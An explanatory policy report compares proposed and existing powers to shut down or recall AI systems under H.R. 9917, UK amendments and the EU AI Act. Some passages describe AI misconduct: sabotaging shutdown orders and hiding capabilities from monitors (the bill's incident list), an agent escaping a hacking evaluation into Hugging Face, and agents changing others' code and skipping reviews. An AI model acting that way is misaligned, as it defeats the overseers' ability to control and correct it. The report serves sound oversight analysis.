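California and New York leave developers to decide whether their incident plans include stopping a model. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament proposed letting governments order shutdowns in an emergency. The main American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop its model. The British proposals would have let a minister shut down whole data centres as well as individual AI systems. Neither country appears to have enacted such a power by early December 2026.

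### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer the section through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

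H.R. 9917 covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. Unlike SB 1047, which used the same sum, the bill does not specify a date for the prices, so it might stop covering a system as computing becomes cheaper.

A company has duties under the bill if it operates a covered system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

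The revenue condition may leave a gap for new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if the condition applies to each model separately, its developer would have no duties for that model until 2028. By then the developer might have replaced it. Counting revenue from all of a company's covered systems would close the gap. CISA could adopt that reading, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

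A company that only publishes weights appears to fall outside the bill, since a download page is hardly "similar" to a hosted service. But many developers of open-weight models also host them, and those with enough revenue would have to be able to shut their models down. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent of SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer", so it could reopen the question, settled by Californian legislators in 2024, of whether the duty extends to copies on other people's computers. CISA could answer that question when it updates the definitions, since it would have to consider how companies make weights available.

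### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA's first rules would also be due within 90 days. They would require each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

Terminating access cuts off customers but lets the company keep running the model internally, whereas stopping inference would presumably end internal use too. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain what it adds to stopping inference. H.R. 9917 also does not mention training runs, which SB 1047 expressly included, so a developer could argue that it does not have to be able to interrupt one.

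When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a range of measures that a company could match to the severity and urgency of a risk. The mildest is to slow the model or give it less computing power. A company could also disable one capability, suspend the whole model or shut it down, and it could switch operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

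The term matches the title of *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams. *Deployment Corrections* describes responses short of removing a model, such as restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use it and switching off particular capabilities. The bill does not cite the paper, but the shared term and similar measures make the paper the likely source. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote only about models whose developers control access, because they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable for open weights. This may help explain why the bill suits hosted models much better than published ones.

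CISA would have to consider the graduated measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it could leave the measures out of the final rules. It would have 90 days for the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build a shutdown capability before they had official advice on how to do it.

### From an incident to an order

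A covered company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it, far longer than SB 1047 allowed. H.R. 9917 lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
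- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (in which testers attack a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing".

Before deciding whether a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence director. If the Secretary then finds that one has, he or she may order the company to act. The action must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, and may include any of the four actions the company must be able to take. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of how it ran), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify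 compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and the Secretary must report to Congress, with no deadline.

Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and makes the shutdown reversible if the order turns out to be a mistake.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a failure to decide counts as a refusal, so the company could wait up to seven days after the order for an answer. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must show before it can restart its model.

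The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that defied an order for the whole week in the example could owe up to $140 million. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception covers the entire section, including emergency orders, so on a literal reading, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed when the order came could spend 30 days repairing it without penalty. Legislators could easily fix this by excluding these orders from the exception.

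### Three incidents under the bill

Supporters introduced the bill in the same week that OpenAI took responsibility for a serious breach. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), an autonomous agent (a model that carries out tasks by using other software) had broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with one of the company's unreleased models. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking skills by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks.

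It is doubtful whether the Secretary could have issued an order in response. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The point about release is weaker, because the bill applies that condition to the company, and OpenAI would probably meet it through its commercial products. The bill defines covered technology only by the cost of computing, so an expensive unreleased model could qualify.

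The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. The government could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, and that nobody intended it to attack a real company. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" need not be controlled, and that the agent was pursuing the kind of goal the test had set. The wording supports either argument. The bill needs some exclusion for testing, because without one developers would risk an order whenever they looked for dangerous behaviour, but it should exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment, so that it clearly covers an escape.

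The emergency power requires an incident that has already happened, so the discovery of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, would not be enough to trigger it. Suppose researchers show that a hosted model will help find and exploit software flaws if users phrase their requests in a certain way. The researchers have caused no damage, and they probably found the jailbreak through structured testing. The Secretary would have to wait for a covered incident, even if the method were spreading online. CISA's rules might require the company to be able to throttle or restrict the model on evidence of a "credible risk", but the Secretary could not use the emergency power on that evidence alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to respond to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and H.R. 9917 would not clearly have given the government another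 way to do so.

The bill works best for a hosted agent that has already caused great damage. For example, an agent that manages purchasing for several retailers might cancel thousands of valid orders over a weekend, causing $100 million in damage. This would be a covered incident because neither the developer nor the retailers intended it. Without waiting for the company's report, the Secretary could order the company to suspend the agent's use for purchasing while leaving the same model available to answer questions. If the damage were only $60 million, the Secretary's power to issue the order would depend on the definition of loss of control.

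That definition sets no minimum level of harm and includes a system that alters operational rules without authorisation, in any context. The emergency power, which applies too late for a dangerous jailbreak, may therefore apply too readily to harmless mistakes. Miller, chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, reports in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the company's own agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. If those agents ran on a covered system, its provider might have to report such behaviour within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could issue an order. The requirement of proportionality should prevent a shutdown over a skipped code review, but CISA could still receive so many reports of minor misbehaviour that it would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

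### Shutting down data centres in the UK

British legislators focused on the computers instead, and tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, a government bill on the security of essential and digital services. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause, NC12, with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. In a debate on June 2, 2026, he complained that the country had "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Sobel, 2026, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*).

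*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed later regulations to give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems they run, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of important computer networks, and that this compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

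Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure communication channel open to the minister and hold regular drills. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. H.R. 9917 does not require drills, set conditions for restarting or give a deadline for explaining a shutdown, and lawmakers could usefully add all three.

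Sobel's clause is narrower than he described to MPs. He said it would also deal with the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres, and would let the government act on sufficient evidence that something *will* go wrong. But the text requires an existing compromise involving an AI system already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model still in training would not normally meet that condition, even if its test results were alarming.

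The Commons finished with the bill on June 16, apparently without adding his clause. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar one with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to August 26, differs mainly in placing duties on AI providers as well as data centre operators. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reports that peers called the power a "vital safety net".

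| | H.R. 9917 | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prepare | Large companies offering covered systems | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| What permits a shutdown | A covered incident that has occurred | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk |
| Report to legislature | Required, no deadline | Within seven days | Within seven days |
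| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | An offence with no stated sentence | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

An order to a data centre, like SB 1047's duty on computing clusters, can stop an open-weight model that someone other than its developer is running there. It also needs no help from the developer, which may be abroad. But a data centre may house many customers, and if the operator cannot tell which machines are running the dangerous system, it might have to cut off other customers too, such as a bank or a hospital.

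Closing UK data centres would also not stop a model that serves British users from servers in Virginia. Clement-Jones's clause could address this by allowing an order to the provider, but the order would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the UK. None of the proposals would stop a copy running on a laptop.

Neither British clause would have helped much with the three incidents above. A jailbreak alone does not compromise a network. The Hugging Face breach did compromise one, but is hard to see as a catastrophic risk to the UK. The $100 million of cancelled orders would not count unless the failure also threatened essential services, national security or lives. The British proposals covered only extreme emergencies, while H.R. 9917 could apply to expensive but ordinary failures.

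Clement-Jones also proposed powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute could set safety standards for certain advanced systems, inspect those systems, and require a company that failed to meet a standard to suspend or restrict its system. It could use these powers when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, without waiting for an incident. They would work better against a dangerous jailbreak than either last-resort clause or H.R. 9917, provided the institute had already written a relevant standard.

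### The British government's alternative

The UK government rejected the last-resort power on September 11. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Clement-Jones argued that ministers lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

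The government's argument is right about an attack launched from abroad, but it does not apply to a system that runs in a British data centre and is disrupting a British hospital. Stopping that system would be useful even if AI elsewhere kept running. A better reason to reject the clause would have been that it left too much to later regulations, including how an operator could stop one customer's system without stopping the others.

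The government was already seeking a related power. Amendments by its minister Baroness Lloyd, on the same August list, would let it direct certain organisations, including providers of essential services, to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product when its use could put national security at risk. The supplier would not have to be based in the UK. The amendments do not mention AI, but they cover "goods, services or facilities", which could include a hosted model. If so, a minister could order an electricity company to disconnect a model without ordering the developer to do anything. This resembles Montana's original proposal for critical infrastructure.

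On October 19 the government tabled an amendment about AI itself. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. Miller found it too weak. He describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and notes that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what it would cover. Both accounts describe a clause for finding out what happened, and neither mentions a power to shut anything down.

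### Who should hold the power?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the fullest criticism of H.R. 9917. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and expects officials to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He adds that companies might do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety.

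His doubt about speed is reasonable, given the consultation with other officials and the 15 days allowed for a report. But the company would already have to be able to stop its own model before any order came, and in a fast-moving attack that ability would probably matter more than the Secretary's power. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, defended the bill in Roll Call by pointing out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down.

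Thierer also fears that regulation will put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. He compares AI with commercial drones, which he believes the United States held back with years of approvals and paperwork. The comparison does not fit H.R. 9917 very well, because the bill does not require anyone to get approval before releasing a model. Moran replied that AI will and should keep advancing, and that people should keep the ability to control it. A shutdown capability is unlikely to be a heavy expense for a company earning at least $500 million from a hosted model, though frequent or badly judged shutdown orders could be.

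Thierer's warning about free speech is more persuasive. A government that can shut down a communications technology might use that power against speech it dislikes, and according to the article, similar fears helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. Lieu has argued that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to stop rogue models, but the process in his bill has weaknesses. The Secretary who issues an order also decides whether to reconsider it, and the order stays in effect in the meantime. Companies would also have to be able to suspend a user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the company's terms of service. Those terms can prohibit a lot of lawful speech, and the bill does not specify whether a company must act on such an identification when there is no emergency.

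Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face breach, but the sponsors' text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 does name the person who decides, but it is much less clear about what a shutdown includes, and its definition of loss of control leaves the Secretary wide discretion over when to act.

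Another worry, as with SB 1047, is that businesses could suddenly lose a hosted model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio raised it in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The only help the bill guarantees is a notice to users, "to the extent practicable", since CISA does not have to adopt the measure on backup systems. Under the British clauses, the High Court could order compensation in some cases where the government had closed premises or turned systems off because it suspected an offence.

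A technical body such as the AI Security Institute would probably understand a faulty model better than a minister would, and a court would be more independent of the government. A minister may be able to act faster than a court and answers to the legislature. To combine these advantages, a minister could issue an order that expires after a few days unless a court extends it, with a technical body advising both. H.R. 9917 comes closest to this with its appeals court, but the company has to bring the case, and the order stays in force if it doesn't.

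### The position in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

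Other American bills had made little visible progress. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt on September 16 to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and that Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. The block did not defeat the Senate bill, but neither version appears to have become law. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have NIST write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would, as introduced, stop states from adding certain new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts in principle that federal rules may override state laws, but opposes a federal standard that prevents states from going further.

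The UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records Lords committee sittings on September 1 and 3. The bill then appears to have returned to the Commons with a clause on AI agents that the Lords had added, and MPs debated it there, probably in late November. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, describes Clement-Jones's proposal as "gone". It argues that organisations would do better to know which systems an agent can reach, and to be able to revoke its access to one without disturbing the rest.

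Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since turned to international negotiation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety. One aim is for people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed Sobel's amendment, welcomed the plan. An international agreement could address the government's objection that people can develop and misuse models abroad, but ministers would still need a power in British law to order a shutdown at home.

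## When can European authorities withdraw or recall an AI system?

Under the AI Act, a national authority can withdraw or recall an AI system that both presents a risk and breaks one of the Act's rules. It can act before anyone gets hurt and without declaring an emergency. This power is already law, unlike the emergency powers proposed in Washington and London. At the end of 2026 it was still narrow in practice, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, had postponed most of the rules for AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

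### What the provider must do without an order

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product.

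Article 14 of the amended Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state, which must depend on what the system does. If a recruiter stops a hiring tool after 1,000 of 2,000 applications, the rest should go to a person rather than be rejected. When a triage tool stops, a nurse should take over its waiting patients.

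Article 14 requires overseers to be able to stop a system only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a written procedure for switching off might be enough for a simple tool. Each deployer, such as an employer, must be able to stop the system it runs, but the provider doesn't have to be able to stop it for every customer at once. In this respect Article 14 is closer to Montana's original proposal than to SB 1047.

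The provider's wider duty comes from *Article 20*. A provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system in breach of the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, without waiting for proof or for an authority to contact it. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities and any notified body (an independent assessor) that certified the system.

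Article 20 does not explicitly require a provider to be able to shut down its system. But a provider that cannot disable its system or reach its customers would struggle to act "immediately", as the article requires, so it has a strong reason to prepare.

### What an authority has to find

If the provider does not do enough, a market surveillance authority can intervene under Article 79 of the EU AI Act. The article uses the definition of risk in the EU's general law on checking products, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A product presents a risk if it could harm certain protected interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable use. For AI systems, those interests are health, safety and fundamental rights.

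European authorities can act against an AI system because of its potential for harm. For example, if a hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign names, an authority could act before any employer has rejected anyone, which H.R. 9917 would not allow. Some risk is acceptable, however. Every triage tool will sometimes misjudge a patient, and the EU AI Act doesn't specify the error rate at which this becomes unreasonable, so authorities and courts will have to decide case by case.

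An authority with "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act. It must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups and, if it identifies risks to fundamental rights, cooperate with the public bodies that protect those rights. For high-risk systems, *Article 74* entitles the authority to the provider's documentation and the data used for training and testing. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

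If the evaluation finds a breach, the authority must require the "relevant operator" to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or a shorter maximum if another EU product law requires one.

An operator can be the provider, an importer, a distributor or a deployer, so the authority could apparently order a deployer to disable a copy that the provider can't reach. An example is the hospital mentioned earlier, which runs a model on its own servers.

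Authorities can issue an order under Article 79 only if they find both a risk and a breach. A general chatbot might give dangerous advice about medicines even though it is not classed as high-risk, uses no banned practice and tells users that it is an AI. An authority could then find a serious risk but no breach, and would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on consumer products.

### From one country to the whole EU

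An operator that obeys a national order must take corrective action for every affected system it has made available in the EU. One authority can therefore get a faulty system corrected or withdrawn in all 27 member states within a few weeks if the company cooperates.

If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures of its own. These can restrict or ban the system, withdraw it or recall it, but only on the authority's national market. The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay, describing the system, the risk and the company's arguments. According to the full text of Article 79, it must also indicate whether the breach involves one or more of the following:

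- a practice that Article 5 of the Act prohibits
- a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements
- shortcomings in the technical standards that providers may use to show compliance
- a breach of the transparency rules in Article 50, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content

The other authorities and the Commission have three months from receiving the notification to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act, and authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions, such as withdrawal, in their own markets.

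The Union safeguard procedure in *Article 81* starts when another country objects to the measure or the Commission considers it contrary to EU law. The Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified. It has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it only about three of the six months. If the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system too. If not, the country that imposed the measure must lift it.

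Article 81 does not suspend the national measure while the Commission decides. This is a sensible compromise because it protects people in the country that found the fault and prevents a single authority from closing the whole EU market. But people in other EU countries may have to wait up to six months for that protection, unless their own authorities open a case.

### Systems that comply and systems with missing paperwork

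Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement in the Act but is still dangerous, perhaps because hospitals use it in ways the requirements don't cover. After evaluating the system and consulting the relevant body for fundamental rights, the authority must require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, within a period the authority may set. The Commission then reviews the national measure, with no fixed deadline.

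Unlike Article 79, Article 82 does not mention withdrawal or recall. Its phrase "all appropriate measures" is probably broad enough to include them if no correction would work, but a company could argue that legislators would have listed them if they had meant to include them. The article also covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to the chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines.

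*Article 83* covers AI systems that have not been shown to be dangerous but fail to meet formal requirements. Examples include a missing CE mark (the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules), an incorrect declaration of conformity, missing technical documentation and a failure to register in the EU's database. The authority must first tell the provider to fix the problem. If it persists, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or ban the system, or to have it recalled or withdrawn.

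Missing technical documentation can justify a recall, because an authority can hardly assess a system without it. A wrongly placed CE mark would rarely justify one.

### What the 2019 regulation adds

Regulation 2019/1020 gives authorities ordinary product inspection powers, and Article 74 of the AI Act extends them to every AI system the Act covers, high-risk or not. Authorities can inspect premises, start investigations on their own initiative and obtain product samples. They can also order a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable, which for software would presumably mean deleting or disabling copies.

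Several of the regulation's definitions suit AI systems well. Supplying a product free of charge counts as making it available if the supply is part of a commercial activity, so a company's free chatbot is not exempt. A risk can be serious enough to need rapid intervention even when its effects are not immediate, which would cover a hiring tool whose discrimination becomes visible only after months of rejections. The regulation also requires online services to cooperate with an authority that asks them, in a specific case, to help reduce the risks from products offered for sale through them. An app store might therefore have to help with a withdrawal.

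The regulation uses the narrower, consumer-law definition of recall. For AI systems, however, the AI Act's definition should prevail, because the 2019 rules give way to more specific rules with the same objective.

*Article 18* (2019) of the regulation also gives companies some protection. An authority must state the exact grounds for its order and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing the order, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. H.R. 9917 provides no hearing before an emergency order, even when there would be time for one.

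### A hiring system from complaint to withdrawal

Suppose a start-up sells a system that ranks job applicants, built on another company's general-purpose model. The start-up never properly checked its training data for bias, although the Act requires this, and the system gives low scores to women who have taken maternity leave. The dates below are invented, except for the start of the high-risk duties, but the deadlines come from the two laws. The calculation ignores public holidays.

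| Date | Event | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The start-up puts the system on the market | High-risk duties for hiring systems apply from 2 December 2027 |
| 6 March 2028 | A rejected applicant complains to the national authority | None for starting or finishing an evaluation |
| 3 July 2028 | The authority finds a risk and a breach, and sends the start-up a proposed order | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
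| 18 July 2028 | The authority orders the start-up to withdraw and recall the system | At most 15 working days to comply |
| 8 August 2028 | The period ends and the start-up has done nothing | The authority must take provisional national measures |
| 10 August 2028 | The Commission and other member states receive the notification | Three months to object |
| 10 November 2028 | If nobody has objected, the measure counts as justified | Other authorities must restrict the system "without undue delay" |
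| 10 February 2029 | If another authority has objected, the Commission must have decided by this date | Six months from the notification |

An EU-wide withdrawal would begin about eight months after the complaint if nobody objected, and up to eleven months if somebody did. The evaluation takes almost four of those months, but the authority could lawfully have taken longer, and a short-staffed one might need a year. The start-up could have ended the matter much sooner by complying with the July order, which would have meant correcting or withdrawing the system throughout the EU by August 8.

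If the system had used a prohibited practice, the period for objections would have ended on September 9, 2028, and the Commission would have had to settle any dispute by October 9. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, even when a prohibited practice is involved.

If a medical triage system is also a medical device, Article 74 applies the procedures in medical device law instead of the Act's, provided that they have the same objective and protect people equally well. Industrial machinery now falls largely outside the Act's enforcement procedures because the Omnibus moved it to a group of products that sector-specific law regulates.

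### What applies before December 2027

The Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed the duties on high-risk systems but left the procedures for authorities in place. An authority may therefore have the power to order a recall but no breach to base it on.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Authorities' procedures (Articles 79 to 83) and transparency rules (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
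| New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including Articles 14 and 20 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, an authority can use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. One prohibited practice is inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A hiring tool that scored candidates' emotions in video interviews would probably fall under this ban, so an authority could already order its withdrawal. But it could not use the high-risk rules against the start-up's biased ranking system until December 2027.

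Articles 82 and 83 formally apply, but both concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. An authority would therefore struggle to use Article 82 as a stopgap against a system that looks dangerous but does not yet have to meet any high-risk requirements.

The Omnibus's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It is fair not to punish companies for failing to meet unfinished standards. But the delay also affects recalls, because it applies to the Article 20 duty to act on a known fault. That duty depends much less on technical standards than the design requirements do.

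The delay will also affect some systems permanently, because the high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the start-up had launched its ranking system in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, the authority could not have used the process in the timeline, however biased the rankings were. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, and the bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

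This exemption suits software poorly. A lift may stay the same for 20 years, but companies often update AI systems, and each update raises the question of whether the change was "significant". A provider might put off a useful safety improvement to avoid losing its exemption.

### National authorities and the AI Office

National authorities are responsible for most AI systems. Under *Article 75*, as amended by the Omnibus, the AI Office has sole responsibility for two groups, in addition to enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The first group contains systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The second contains systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for some systems that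 would otherwise belong to the first group, including those used in critical infrastructure, in the administration of justice and in products under Annex I.

A national authority would still supervise the start-up's hiring system because another company made the underlying model. If OpenAI sold a hiring system built on its own GPT model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would still supervise the employers that used the system. A member of the public may not know who made the model inside a product, but the AI Office can refer a misdirected complaint to the relevant national authority, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

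The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can order a withdrawal or recall itself, but it must first notify the national authority in each affected market. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In the meantime, the national authority can't issue its own order to the provider, even if people are already being harmed.

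The AI Office must send a company preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules. It may also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. A formal decision gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply, so it is unclear whether the 15-working-day limit in Article 79 also applies to the AI Office.

The AI Office can enforce its orders by imposing a penalty on a company for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the maximum would be €500,000 a day.

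Some countries were slow to appoint the authorities that would use these powers. Member states had to designate them by August 2, 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points named bodies in only 8 of the 27. Three of those, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, still awaited a final national decision. France, Germany, Austria and Poland were among the countries missing from the list. Because the list covers only contact points, some countries may have been further along in appointing other authorities, and others have probably made appointments since.

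It is unclear whether any authority has ordered a withdrawal or recall under Article 79. Authorities had little opportunity to do so by the end of 2026, since the procedure had applied only since August and most duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. The first national order might also attract little notice, because Article 79 only requires national authorities to notify the Commission and other member states, whereas the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments.

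## Can the European Commission recall a general-purpose AI model?

The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a general-purpose AI model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act and has applied since August 2, 2026. National authorities can act only against AI systems, so they can order a hiring tool off the market but not the model inside it, which may also run in thousands of other products. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent companies formal questions, but there was no public sign that it had asked anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

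### How a case could lead to a recall request

The Commission handles these cases through its AI Office. A Commission FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes informal technical discussions with companies as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases that discussion does not settle.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

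*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to assess compliance. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists examples, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model.

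Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on July 20, evaluators may also get access to the model's weights, the servers that host it and everything that the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, supported this rule because a company that could watch the tests might adapt its model's behaviour to them.

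These powers could make a large practical difference. In May 2026, before they applied, the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings with Anthropic about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

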